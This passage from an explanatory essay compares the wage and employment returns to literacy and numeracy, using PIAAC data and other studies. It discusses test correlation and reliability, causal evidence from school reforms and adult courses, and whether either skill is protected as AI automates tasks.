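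PIAAC does not test writing, so its only evidence on writing comes from the questions about activities. In similar equations, men who wrote one standard deviation more often at work earned about 3% more, compared with about 5% for reading and 4% for numeracy, and the returns for women were not significantly different. These figures measure how often people write rather than how well, and someone who fills in delivery notes all day may write more often than a lawyer who drafts one contract a week. They also do not establish that writing more would raise anyone's pay, because employers may give the writing to staff they already value and pay well.

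### How the definition of employability changes the answer

Estimates of the effect on employment depend on whom a study includes, and this choice matters far more than any made in the studies of pay. Stijepic (2020), in *Employment effects of skills around the world*, compared people who had jobs with everyone who did not, using Cycle 1 data on people aged 25 to 54 in 32 countries. One standard deviation of numeracy was associated with an 8.4-point higher probability of having a job. Hanushek and colleagues had found a similar difference of 8.3 points for people aged 35 to 54. Lassébie and colleagues, using Cycle 2, found a difference of only 0.65 points.

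Most of the difference comes from people who are not looking for work. Stijepic found that extra numeracy lowered the probability of being out of the labour force by 6.4 percentage points and the probability of being unemployed by 2.1. Lassébie and colleagues exclude people outside the labour force, who account for about three-quarters of the association. They also compare people with equal education and similar family backgrounds, which further reduces their estimate.

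Lassébie and colleagues calculate that, among people in the labour force, the association between numeracy and having a job weakened by 1.3 points between the two cycles. This implies that it was about 2 points in Cycle 1, three times the 2023 figure.

In the OECD's report on Cycle 2, with education held constant, people with numeracy one standard deviation higher were 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force and, if they were in it, 0.9 points more likely to have a job. Lassébie and colleagues' estimate for having a job is slightly lower, at 0.65 points. They also control for work experience, which may remove some of the association because people who have been unemployed have less experience.

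The two OECD figures can be combined. If four-fifths of adults are in the labour force and 95% of those have jobs, a 4-point rise in participation adds about 3.8 points to the share of all adults with a job. The better chance of finding work adds about 0.7, for a total of 4.5. By this estimate, numeracy still had a substantial association with employment in 2023, even among people with the same education. The 0.65 figure alone does not show this. But the 4.5-point figure also reflects illness and early retirement, because it counts people outside the labour force.

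The table lists the main estimates, each for a one-standard-deviation increase in skill. Pay figures are percentages, and employment figures are percentage points.

| Outcome | Source | People | Comparison | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Vignoles and colleagues | Britons aged 34 in 2004 | Both skills together; childhood scores and family background | 14% | 11% |
| Hourly pay | Hanushek and colleagues | Full-time workers aged 35–54, 23 countries, Cycle 1 | Each skill alone; no control for schooling | 17.1% | 17.8% |
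| Hourly pay | Hanushek and colleagues | Same | Both skills together; no control for schooling | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| Hourly pay | OECD | Workers aged 25–65, Cycle 2 | Equal education | 8% | 9% |
| Hourly pay | Lassébie and colleagues | Employees aged 25–65, Cycle 2 | Equal education | No figure | 11% |
| Hourly pay | Lassébie and colleagues | Same | Equal education, same occupation | No figure | 7% |
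| Hourly pay | OECD | Full-time workers aged 25–65, Cycle 2 | Equal education, same occupation and industry | 7% | 8.5% |
| Mostly in work | Vignoles and colleagues | British women aged 34 | Both skills together; full controls | 3.5 | 1.8 (not significant) |
| Mostly in work | Vignoles and colleagues | British men aged 34 | Both skills together; full controls | 0.7 (not significant) | 2.3 |
| Has a job | Stijepic | All adults aged 25–54, 32 countries, Cycle 1 | Everyone without a job included | No figure | 8.4 |
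| In the labour force | OECD | Adults aged 25–65, Cycle 2 | Equal education | No figure | 4 |
| Has a job | OECD | Same, labour force only | Equal education | No figure | 0.9 |
| Has a job | Lassébie and colleagues | Labour force aged 25–65, Cycle 2 | Equal education and experience | No figure | 0.65 |

The employment rows have no figures for literacy, which is a serious gap. The OECD says that its results are very similar when it uses literacy instead of numeracy, and average scores support this. In 2023, employed people scored higher than people out of the labour force by 0.62 of a standard deviation in numeracy and 0.60 in literacy. They scored higher than unemployed people by 0.40 in numeracy and 0.35 in literacy. These averages don't account for age or education, but they give little reason to think that one skill matters much more than the other for having a job.

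Numeracy seems more closely tied to full-time work than literacy. Full-time workers scored 13 points higher in numeracy than part-time workers, while the OECD found no significant difference in literacy. Sex may explain part of the numeracy gap, since women more often work part-time and tend to score lower than men in numeracy.

### The weaker link with employment since Cycle 1

Numeracy may have become less important for getting a job because jobs became easier to get. Most countries collected their Cycle 1 data in 2011–2012, when unemployment was still high after the financial crisis. By 2022–2023 many employers were short of staff. The OECD found that the link between numeracy and employment tended to weaken most in countries where unemployment had fallen most.

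Stijepic's results from Cycle 1 are consistent with this. When unemployment was twice as high relative to employment, the association between numeracy and having a job was 1.9 to 2.3 points stronger. If that pattern held over time, halving unemployment would weaken the association by about two points, more than the 1.3-point decline Lassébie and colleagues measured. However, Stijepic's figure also covers people who were not looking for work.

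Lassébie and colleagues suggest that technology may have contributed, since computers and, more recently, AI let less skilled workers do tasks that once required more skill. AI can hardly have had much effect, because language models had barely entered most workplaces when the interviews took place. If technology had made numeracy much less useful at work, its return in pay should have fallen in more countries. Between the two cycles, that return fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average, which is not statistically significant. It fell clearly in Singapore, Slovakia and the United States, rose in France, and did not change significantly elsewhere. A shortage of workers could instead help people with weak numeracy find jobs without much reducing the pay advantage of more numerate colleagues.

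## Why the two skills are hard to separate

People who read well are usually good with numbers too. In Cycle 1 of PIAAC, the two scores had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that either score perfectly predicts the other. This means the two scores share about 76% of their variation (0.87²). When economists estimate what numeracy is worth to people who read equally well, they have only the remaining 24% to work with. Their estimate depends on people whose two scores differ, and most people's differ only a little. If scores follow a bell curve, about two adults in three have standardised scores less than half a standard deviation apart.

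Correlations between skills were even higher in the earlier International Adult Literacy Survey, at above 0.9, which according to Hanushek and colleagues made it virtually impossible to tell one skill from another. In PIAAC, problem solving with computers is less closely correlated with literacy (0.79) and numeracy (0.73) than those two are with each other.

Much of the overlap between literacy and numeracy is real, but some of it comes from the tests. Schools teach both subjects to the same children, and Grinyer found that the best predictor of both skills among adults in England was their highest qualification.

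### How the overlap magnifies small differences

The returns that Hanushek and colleagues found for each skill alone, 17.8% for numeracy and 17.1% for literacy, are only 0.7 percentage points apart. The joint returns, 12.0% and 6.8%, are 5.2 points apart. The arithmetic that links the two sets of figures also runs backwards, from the single returns to the joint ones:

- numeracy: (17.8 − 0.87 × 17.1) / (1 − 0.87²) = 12.0
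- literacy: (17.1 − 0.87 × 17.8) / (1 − 0.87²) = 6.6

Rounding accounts for most of the small difference from the published 6.8. The joint returns therefore add almost no information beyond the two single returns and the correlation. The gap between the joint returns is the gap between the single returns divided by 1 − 0.87, or 0.13, so it is nearly eight times as large. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be 20 times as large.

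So a small flaw in the data can greatly change the estimated returns. Suppose each skill had a single return of 17.8%, and so a joint return of 9.5%, but a defect in the literacy test lowered literacy's single return to 17.1%. An economist would then conclude that numeracy is worth nearly twice as much as literacy.

The gap in the international sample is unlikely to be due to chance, because 35,854 workers are enough to estimate even the joint returns quite precisely. Estimates for single countries are less precise. In Germany and the United Kingdom, the standard error of the return to numeracy alone was 1.3 percentage points. Adding literacy, which has a correlation of 0.87 with numeracy, roughly doubles that error, and the gap between the two returns then has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The five countries where literacy had no significant return of its own may have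 had too few workers in the sample to detect one.

Literacy and numeracy scores also predict pay about equally well, and using both adds little. Numeracy, sex and experience together account for 20.8% of the variation in pay within countries. Replacing numeracy with literacy gives 19.6%, and using both gives 21.4%.

### Reading in the numeracy test

Respondents in the Skills for Life survey read the numeracy questions in English from a laptop screen, and the interviewer could not read them aloud. Grinyer notes that someone who could not read would therefore score badly in numeracy even if their maths was reasonable. This may partly explain why 91% of adults below Level 1 in literacy were also below Level 1 in numeracy. The survey had no spoken arithmetic test to show how many of them could calculate.

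A numeracy test that requires reading also makes joint estimates understate the value of literacy. If two workers have the same numeracy score but one reads much better, her reading earned her a few marks on the test, so she is probably slightly worse with numbers than the other worker. An economist who attributes the difference in their pay to reading alone will therefore underestimate what reading is worth.

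PIAAC's numeracy questions use short, plain wording, which reduces the effect of reading skill on numeracy scores but does not remove it. In the International Adult Literacy Survey, numeracy could instead have affected literacy scores, because the literacy tasks included tables and charts.

### What errors in the tests can do

No test measures a skill perfectly, because people have bad days, guess well or happen to get questions that suit them. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences in skill. When two skills are strongly correlated, a difference in reliability between their tests can make one skill look much more valuable than the other.

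Suppose, with invented values, that each skill truly raises pay by 9% per standard deviation, the true skills have a correlation of 0.95, and the tests have a reliability of 0.90 for numeracy and 0.80 for literacy. A regression on the test scores then gives a return of about 11.4% for numeracy and 6.5% for literacy. Because the skills are so closely correlated, the numeracy score captures some of the true literacy that the less reliable literacy test misses, so part of literacy's effect on pay appears in the estimate for numeracy.

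Hanushek and colleagues derive a formula for the same problem with schooling. Suppose that only skill raises pay, by γ per standard deviation, and that schooling has no effect of its own but is measured without error. The estimated return to schooling will then be

γ × ρ × e / (e + 1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between schooling and true skill, and e is the variance of the test error as a multiple of the variance in true skill. If γ is 20%, ρ is 0.5 and e is 0.25, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.80, schooling appears to raise pay by 2.5%. That is a modest mistake. But if a second skill takes the place of schooling, with a perfect test, no value to employers and a correlation of 0.9 with the useful skill, its estimated return is 10.2%. These values are also invented, and the second case is an extreme one.

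Less extreme values can also reproduce the published results. Suppose the true skills have a correlation of 0.95, the reliabilities are 0.95 for numeracy and 0.88 for literacy, and both skills have a return of 9.4%. The test scores will then have a correlation of 0.87, the single returns will be 17.8% for numeracy and 17.1% for literacy, and the joint returns will be 11.9% and 6.8%. Hanushek and colleagues found almost exactly these figures. Equal returns and slightly unequal test reliabilities could have produced them, but so could a higher return to numeracy and equally reliable tests. If the literacy test is the more reliable of the two, numeracy's true lead is larger than the estimated one.

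Knowing how reliable the tests are would help to choose between these explanations, but Hanushek and colleagues had no figures for this. They add that the usual way of measuring reliability, giving people the same test twice, would understate the error anyway, because employers pay for more than the tests cover.

PIAAC scores are more complicated than true skill plus random error because statisticians draw each person's plausible scores from a model that combines test answers with background information. They design the model to estimate averages and correlations accurately for the whole population. The 0.87 figure may therefore already be close to the correlation between the skills themselves. If so, test error would explain less of numeracy's lead than the invented examples suggest.

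One attempt to correct for test error cannot show which skill matters more, because it assumes that literacy has no effect on pay except as a sign of numeracy. When Hanushek and colleagues predicted numeracy from literacy, the estimated return to numeracy rose from 17.8% to 20.1%. If random error were the whole reason, the numeracy test would have a reliability of 17.8 / 20.1, or 0.89. But if literacy has its own effect on pay, the estimate would rise even with perfect tests, because the method amounts to dividing the return to literacy, measured alone, by the correlation between the two skills (17.1% / 0.87 = 19.7%). The higher figure may still be a better guide to the value of skill in general.

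The two tests in Skills for Life were scored differently. A person's literacy level depended on how hard the questions were by the end of the test, while their numeracy level was based on total points across all the questions. Grinyer could use this total to identify people above Level 2 in numeracy, who earned 19% more than those at Level 2, the largest gap on either scale. He could not look for a similar premium among excellent readers because the literacy test produced no total.

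### General ability

IZA World of Labor notes that employers may really be paying for IQ, motivation or social skills, which literacy and numeracy tests are not designed to measure. Grinyer observes that the Skills for Life tests are not very different from the aptitude tests that some employers give applicants.

General ability raises both scores, but it cancels out when economists compare the two skills only if both tests reflect it equally. Working out which value someone has entered wrongly in a calculator, a numeracy task, may take more general reasoning than finding a sentence about crackers, a literacy task. In that case numeracy would have the larger return even if employers cared about neither skill in itself.

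Grinyer cites results from the British cohort born in 1958 that suggest ability has its own effect on pay. People in the top fifth for maths at age 7 had a pay premium of 10%, even after researchers controlled for their literacy and numeracy as adults. Controlling for ability at 7 reduced the premium for adult literacy and numeracy by about 17%.

Grinyer shows that controlling for ability creates a dilemma. Estimates without controls are too high, but ability, schooling, training and experience also produce the skills. An economist who controlled for all of them with perfect data would find that literacy and numeracy both have a return of zero, because there would be nothing left for them to explain. Every published estimate lies between these extremes, and its size depends partly on how much of the benefit of education the economist believes comes through the skills.

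Researchers can avoid the dilemma if people end up with different skills for reasons unrelated to their talent, such as a change in the law.

### Studies of school reforms and exams

Researchers have found several such accidents, but none that lets them test literacy and numeracy equally. Some affected both skills at once, and others affected only one.

The best-known source is changes in compulsory-schooling laws, which keep some teenagers in school longer than others because of where and when they were born. Hanushek and colleagues used these changes to estimate the return to skill and got a higher result than in their ordinary regressions. Jimeno, Lacuesta and colleagues (2016), in *Education, Labour Market Experience and Cognitive Skills*, cite the same research as finding that an extra compulsory year in the United States raised skills by only 2.7% to 2.9% of a standard deviation. At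 that rate, raising skills by a full standard deviation would take about 35 years of school, so the estimated return per standard deviation is a very large extrapolation. An extra year of school also improves reading and arithmetic together, and may lead to a certificate that itself raises pay.

*Skills, earnings, and employment* (Hampf, Wiederhold and Woessmann, 2017) applied similar methods to PIAAC data and looked at employment as well as pay. Its estimates were also larger than those from ordinary regressions. Some of them rely on differences in skill that come from parents' education, which is less convincing than a change in the law because educated parents can also help their children find good jobs. The study strengthens the case that skills raise pay and employment, but it does not separate the effect of reading from that of numeracy.

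Studies of reforms to maths teaching come closer to isolating one skill. *Is There a Causal Effect of High School Math on Labor Market Outcomes?* (Joensen and Nielsen, 2009) examines a Danish pilot scheme of the 1980s that let pupils combine advanced maths with a wider choice of other subjects. Pupils who took advanced maths because of the scheme later earned more, in part through getting further in education. They were already on an academic track, so the result is weak evidence about basic numeracy.

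Goodman's *The Labor of Division* (2019) covers a broader group. American states raised the number of maths courses that pupils needed to finish high school, and Goodman compared pupils who left school before and after the changes. Black students took more maths as a result, and each additional course raised the later earnings of those affected by about 10%. The changes made no difference to the courses or earnings of white students. This is good evidence that school maths can raise the earnings of people who would not have chosen it. But the effect of a course can't be compared directly with the effect of a standard deviation of numeracy, and no matching study has measured what an extra English course would have done for the same pupils.

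The best-known study for English, *Entry through the narrow door* (Machin, McNally and Ruiz-Valenzuela, 2020), followed pupils in England who narrowly passed or narrowly failed GCSE English, which pupils take at 16. Those who just missed a grade C were about nine percentage points less likely to start a higher-level course, and about four points more likely to have dropped out of education by 18. Pupils just above and just below the boundary read and write about equally well, so the harm comes from missing the grade and the opportunities that depend on it, not from weaker literacy. Comparing this result with Goodman's would therefore mean comparing the value of a certificate with the value of a course.

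### Courses for adults

Grinyer's study is the closest to a direct comparison, because it used Skills for Life to estimate the effects of both adult maths and adult English courses. He left out people with higher education and matched those who had taken a course with those who had not, using age, sex, qualifications, parents' education, health and several other characteristics. About 215 people had taken a maths course and 249 an English course.

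People who had taken either course earned no more than their matches. Grinyer also estimated how much a course would raise the earnings of people who had never taken one, who tended to have fewer qualifications. The effect was 15% for maths and a statistically insignificant 5.5% for English. For maths courses, the estimate was a gain of 24% if people had finished more than three years earlier and a loss of 30% if they had finished more recently. The loss is very uncertain because only 48 people had taken a recent maths course. To explain it, Grinyer suggests that people often sign up after a setback such as redundancy and then start again in a badly paid job.

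Better numeracy is unlikely to explain the whole 15% gain. Grinyer estimates that a maths course would raise non-participants' numeracy by about 0.3 of a level. In the same survey, one more level of numeracy at the lower end of the scale went with 6% to 13% higher earnings, so 0.3 of a level should mean about 2% to 4%. Most of the rest probably reflects unmeasured differences, such as ambition, between people who take courses and people who don't.

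The comparison between maths and English is weaker still. The survey covered training in "basic maths" but English at any level. English was not the first language of 14% of people who had taken an English course, compared with 2% of those who had not. Many of these non-native speakers were probably learning the language, whereas a native speaker would take a course to improve their reading.

The 1958 cohort offers another approach, because its members took tests at both 16 and 37. Machin, McIntosh and Vignoles (2001), whose results Grinyer summarises, found that people who had risen in the numeracy rankings between those ages were more likely to have a job, and those who had risen in the literacy rankings had higher wages. But men who started in the bottom two-fifths earned only 2% more for moving up, against an average of 8%. Following the same people over time helps to rule out fixed traits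 such as IQ as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether better skills led to better jobs or the jobs improved the skills.

### Jobs that train one skill more than the other

Jimeno and colleagues examined that question with PIAAC data from eight European countries. They subtracted each worker's literacy score from their numeracy score, and the amount of basic reading in their job from the amount of basic numerical work. They then tested whether workers whose jobs involved more numerical work relative to reading also had higher numeracy relative to literacy. General ability raises both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect.

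Some jobs use literacy more than numeracy and others the reverse, even among people who left school early. In this study, personal care workers read guides and emails more often than average but seldom used a calculator. Street vendors worked with fractions and percentages but did almost no reading.

Among workers with only basic schooling, those whose jobs involved all the basic number tasks and none of the basic reading tasks scored 12% of a standard deviation higher in numeracy relative to literacy than those whose jobs involved both equally. Among workers with a high-school education, the difference was 4%. Jimeno and colleagues argue that using a calculator at work can teach high-school graduates very little, so this 4% must come from people who are good with numbers choosing such jobs. They subtract the 4% from the figure for workers with basic schooling and attribute the remaining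 7% or so to learning at work. This assumes that people with little schooling choose jobs in the same way as people with more, and they call their results preliminary.

The joint returns to literacy and numeracy depend on the gap between a person's two scores. Because the scores have a correlation of 0.87, that gap has a standard deviation of only 0.51 when both are standardized. An effect of 7% to 12% of a standard deviation is small compared with the full spread of numeracy, but 12% is nearly a quarter of the gap's standard deviation. If jobs that involve a lot of numerical work also pay better for other reasons, part of numeracy's apparent lead over literacy could come from the jobs people hold.

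This study measures test scores, so it doesn't estimate how much either skill raises pay. IZA World of Labor calls for experiments with adult courses to find out. A fair experiment would assign people at random to a reading course, a maths course of the same length, or neither, and follow their pay for well over three years. It would also have to be very large. If the return to skills was 9% per standard deviation, a course that raised someone's score by a sixth of a standard deviation would raise their pay by about 1.5%. Given how widely wages vary in the PIAAC countries, an experiment would need roughly 13,000 employed people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, and many more to show that one course raised pay by more than the other.

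## What it means for a skill to be protected from automation

Calling a skill protected from automation may mean that machines cannot do the tasks that need it, that the jobs that use it will not shrink, or that it will still raise a worker's pay once machines can do those tasks. A skill can be protected in one of these senses and not in the others.

Taxi drivers used to stand out by knowing the streets of their city, until satellite navigation could find the way for them. Neil Thompson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MIT Sloan that this led to lower wages but many more drivers. Similarly, *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that ride-hailing apps cut drivers' pay by about 20% and tripled their number. Driving jobs were safe, but drivers who had spent years learning the streets lost their advantage.

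Autor and Thompson (2025) estimate in *Expertise* that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell by almost a third, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, as computers took over much of the recording and reconciling. Their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by 39% over the same period, from $13.07 to $18.17.

Some abilities are hard for machines but earn workers no extra pay. Autor and Thompson's examples are greeting customers and boxing light items. Almost any adult can do these things without training, so employers have no reason to pay more for them.

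A skill is protected if it keeps its value to workers after AI can do some or all of the tasks that used it. This depends on whether AI substitutes for the skill, lowering demand for people who have it, or complements it, raising that demand. The same machine can do both, as Todd (2025) explains in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American bank branch from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers kept growing until 2008. Cash machines substituted for counting money and complemented talking to customers. Then online banking spread, customers needed branches less, and teller jobs declined.

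### Three arguments about words and numbers

The argument that numeracy protects workers from automation better than literacy depends on two claims, that numeracy pays more and that AI is worse with numbers than with language. The first has only modest support, since numeracy's lead in pay is usually small and depends on the tests and controls used. The second was reasonable a few years ago. In an OECD assessment published in 2023, experts put AI's success rate on PIAAC's numeracy questions at 66% to 73%, lower than in literacy. By 2025, however, Todd described AI as beyond PhD level on well-defined mathematical questions.

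Organisations that promote numeracy reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Policy Connect's *Count on It* (2026), a British report, argues that numeracy is key to whether people benefit from AI. People need a sense of scale and proportion to notice that a figure looks wrong or that an answer is only likely. CSIS's *Building the AI Workforce* gives the example of a financial analyst who no longer builds statistical models by hand but still has to understand how uncertain a forecast is. If this is right, numeracy complements AI and will remain useful however good AI gets at calculating.

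But the same reasoning applies to literacy, because a user also has to read closely to notice that an answer doesn't address the question. In a survey reported by Policy Connect, 42% of people who knew of AI tools agreed that using them requires good literacy, and only 25% said the same of numeracy. Policy Connect concludes that people overlook the need for numeracy. The survey measures opinion, so it cannot show which skill helps more.

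Nearly every job involves some reading or writing, although a few, such as street vending, involve almost no reading. Language models can read and write, so there is reason to expect AI to affect more jobs through language than through numbers. This has led to the argument that literacy is the skill in danger, but a machine that has a skill does not necessarily threaten the workers who use it. Personal care workers, for example, read a good deal at work, but they are employed to give care. If AI summaries saved one of them half an hour in an eight-hour shift, there would still be seven and a half hours of care to give. Exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, does not measure whether the job will shrink or grow. High exposure through language is therefore not a reason to expect good readers to earn less.

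The investor Peter Thiel said in February 2024 that AI "seems much worse for the math people than the word people". The economist Tyler Cowen had asked him, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Political Theology* (2024), whether people who write and play with ideas would lose their influence because of AI. People had told Thiel that AI would be able to solve every US Math Olympiad problem within three to five years. He also complained that society uses maths as a test for everything, as when medical schools weed out applicants through physics and calculus. As a young man he had thought chess would be just as good a test, until computers undermined that idea in 1997, and he expected the same to happen to maths.

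Thiel did not say why AI would master maths before other work, but Todd supplies a reason. Developers train recent models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they grade a model's attempts at a task and adjust it to make high grades more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in much of maths and coding, and poorly for something like building a company, where success takes years to show. The combined argument is that AI will master maths early because the answers are easy to check, and that the skills AI masters first will lose their value first.

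Todd's account of training is sound, and AI's rapid progress in maths fits it. But "word people" are not safe just because AI mastered maths early. Models learned to write in many styles by predicting text, without needing anyone to mark their answers right or wrong. Todd lists routine writing, copy-editing and translation alongside maths and coding as skills with an uncertain future. Olympiad problems also have little in common with everyday numeracy, such as spotting a wrong figure in a wallpaper order.

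Thiel's complaint about maths as an entrance test may matter more for pay than his forecast does. Much of numeracy's effect on pay comes through education. If universities stopped selecting students by their maths, part of that benefit could disappear even if employers asked the same of their staff as before.

### Why present pay is a poor guide

Each of these arguments uses a skill's position today as evidence of its later value. This is clearest in the argument for numeracy, which depends on the assumption that a skill with a high return now will still have one after automation.

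The wage return to a skill is a price, and it depends on how scarce the skill is relative to demand. In Cycle 1 of PIAAC, the return to numeracy was more than twice as high in the United States as in Sweden, although employers in both countries could buy much the same technology. AI can make a skill less scarce by doing the work itself, but it can also raise demand for the skill by making related work cheaper. The current return is little help in predicting which effect will be larger.

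A numeracy test score also reflects ability at several tasks. Employers who pay more for numerate staff are paying for some mixture of calculating, reading charts and noticing mistakes, and AI may take over one of these without the others. As an invented example, suppose the wage return to numeracy is 10%, with 6 points from calculating and 4 from judging whether a result makes sense. If AI does the calculating and nothing else changes, the return falls to 4%. If AI also produces so many results that judgement becomes three times as valuable, the return rises to 12%.

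In one pair of occupations that Autor and Thompson compare, pay in 1980 did not predict which would pay more in 2018. In 1980, American stock and inventory clerks earned $14.30 an hour, 9% more than accounting clerks. Both occupations kept records and worked with figures, and computers could take over many of their tasks. By 2018, inventory clerks earned $12.43 an hour, and accounting clerks earned 46% more than that. This is only one pair, which Autor and Thompson chose to illustrate their theory.

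Todd's central claim is that AI lowers the value of the skills it has and raises the value of those it lacks, because the tasks left to people delay the rest of the work. If AI can write a program in minutes, for example, the project waits for someone to decide what the program should do. Todd expects a skill to gain value if it is hard for AI, helps people use AI, produces things that customers would buy much more of, and takes others a long time to learn.

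A skill that meets only one of these conditions may gain little value. AI cannot easily copy the work of a tailor who makes bespoke Neapolitan suits, but better AI does not make the tailor more useful, so Todd expects the value of tailoring to grow only about as fast as incomes in general. Diners may always prefer human waiters, but many people can learn the job quickly, which limits how far waiters' pay can rise.

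Basic literacy and numeracy meet these criteria to a similar degree. AI can read and calculate, most adults in rich countries can do both at a simple level, and both skills help people instruct AI and check its work. Fewer people have advanced skills in either. Todd's article is career advice, and he supports his criteria with economic reasoning and examples but does not test how well they predict pay.

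### When faster writing creates or destroys jobs

How many jobs survive a gain in speed depends on whether customers would buy much more at a lower price. Suppose a consultant's report takes 10 hours, 4 of them spent writing, and AI cuts the writing to 1 hour, so that each report takes 7 hours. If wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 30%.

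How many more reports customers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e. If e is 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. Sales become 0.7^(−e) times their old level, and each report needs 0.7 times the old hours, so employment becomes 0.7 × 0.7^(−e), or 0.7^(1−e), times its old level.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Reports sold | Employment | Hours spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 20% | down 16% | down 70% |
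| 1 | up 43% | unchanged | down 64% |
| 2 | up 104% | up 43% | down 49% |

Hours spent on tasks other than writing rise in proportion to the number of reports. At an elasticity of 2, the firm employs 43% more people but needs half as many hours of writing in total. Writing hours would grow only if the elasticity were above about 3.9. Jobs that use a skill can therefore be safe, and even increase in number, while the amount of work that requires the skill shrinks.

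Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the rule that higher productivity raises employment in an industry if the price elasticity of demand, e, is above 1 and lowers it if e is below 1. He also argues that e tends to fall as a product gets cheaper. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry took on more workers. Once most people had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts did little to increase sales. American makers of broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although foreign competition caused some of that loss. Demand for some kinds of written work may likewise respond more to price than demand for others. Todd points out that he would not file more tax returns if they became cheaper, whereas people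 took many more taxi rides when the price fell.

Cutting the report in this example from 10 hours to 7 raises productivity by 43%. Most experiments in real workplaces find smaller gains from AI, of 15% to 30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Under the same formula, gains of 15% to 30% would reduce employment by 7% to 12% at an elasticity of 0.5 and increase it by 15% to 30% at an elasticity of 2.

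The result also depends on how much of the saving firms pass on to customers. If they passed on only half, the price would fall by 15%, and employment would drop by 3% even at an elasticity of 2. The formula also assumes that people still do the rest of the job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers to fill whole positions. In the simulation, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's rule predicts more jobs, and the losses nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and 8.

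### Which tasks automation removes

The calculation for the consultant's report holds wages fixed, so it cannot show what happens to pay. Autor and Thompson theorize that pay depends on whether automation removes a job's expert tasks or the simpler ones that support them.

One model ranks tasks by the expertise they need, on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers can do only tasks at or below their own level. They must do every task in their job that machines don't. Suppose the hardest task is at 0.5 in one job and 0.8 in another, and the level of task that machines can do rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In the easier job, machines take over all the expert tasks, leaving only generic ones such as moving boxes. Anyone can do those, so newcomers arrive and pay falls. In the harder job, machines take over only supporting tasks. The job still requires someone at 0.8, who gets more done, and pay rises.

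According to Autor and Thompson, basic bookkeeping was a supporting task for accounting clerks, and once it was automated they spent more of their time solving problems, which fewer people could do. Inventory clerks lost some of their most expert tasks, such as computing prices, and were left largely with counting and stocking. Economists call a task routine if it follows explicit rules, and these examples show that a routine task can be either expert or inexpert, depending on the job.

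The same is true of work with words. In their later essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) note that proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads well therefore frees the professor for harder work and removes much of what made the assistant worth hiring. If automating such a narrow task can help one worker and hurt another, a single verdict on whether literacy or numeracy as a whole is protected is unlikely to be right.

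To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks of 303 American occupations in the late 1970s and in 2018. They measured expertise by the words in official task descriptions, assuming that rare, specialised words indicate specialised knowledge. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, pay rose by about 1.8% and employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. Separately from expertise, occupations with 10% more tasks had 3.3% higher pay and 14% more employment.

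These results support the theory's predictions about pay better than its predictions about employment. When Autor and Thompson looked only at changes they could predict from the routine tasks each occupation had at the start, pay still moved as the theory predicts, but the effects on employment were not statistically significant. They also accept that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because businesses needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping.

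Changes in expertise account for less than 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so the theory is a poor guide to pay growth in any single occupation. Autor and Thompson also cannot tell how much of the rise in average pay came from the same workers earning more and how much came from better-paid people replacing them. Average pay in an occupation can therefore rise without benefiting everyone who worked in it, such as a clerk who lost her job while those who stayed earned more.

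Some early evidence suggests that the pattern extends to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Klein Teeselink and Carey, who studied job postings in 39 countries and found slightly higher wages after the launch of ChatGPT in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

### If AI can do every task

A skill can complement AI only while people still do some tasks. If AI and robots could do everything better and more cheaply, no human skill would be scarce, and it would not matter whether a worker was better with words or numbers.

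Economic models support this. Todd describes one by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s, when machines take over the last tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also finds that wages collapse under full automation but can rise forever if enough tasks can't be automated. It also raises the possibility that a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while most people's labour loses its value.

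So the objection is right about complete automation, but whether and when that will come is disputed. The writer Holden Karnofsky, in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, replies that AI could put people out of work for good only if it outperformed them at essentially every valuable task, including care work, where people want human contact, and intricate manual work. Autor and Thompson add that new kinds of work keep appearing. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But they warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old expertise has lost its value.

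These replies give more reason to expect good wages in general than to expect higher pay for literacy or numeracy. If the work left to people were mostly nursing, plumbing and childcare, it could pay very well without paying good readers more than poor ones. Either skill would still earn a premium only if the remaining work needed it and too few people had it.

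## What happened to numeracy when calculation was automated

Machines could calculate decades before they could write prose, so the effects of automating arithmetic have had time to appear. Hardly anyone now does sums by hand for a living. Yet in Cycle 1 of PIAAC, about thirty years after the first electronic spreadsheet, numeracy still had a return of 17.8%, slightly above literacy. Whether reading and writing will also keep their value depends on why numeracy did.

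### Fewer clerks and more accountants

Until the mid-twentieth century, observatories, engineers and armies employed people called "computers" to do long calculations by hand. Electronic machines then ended the occupation.

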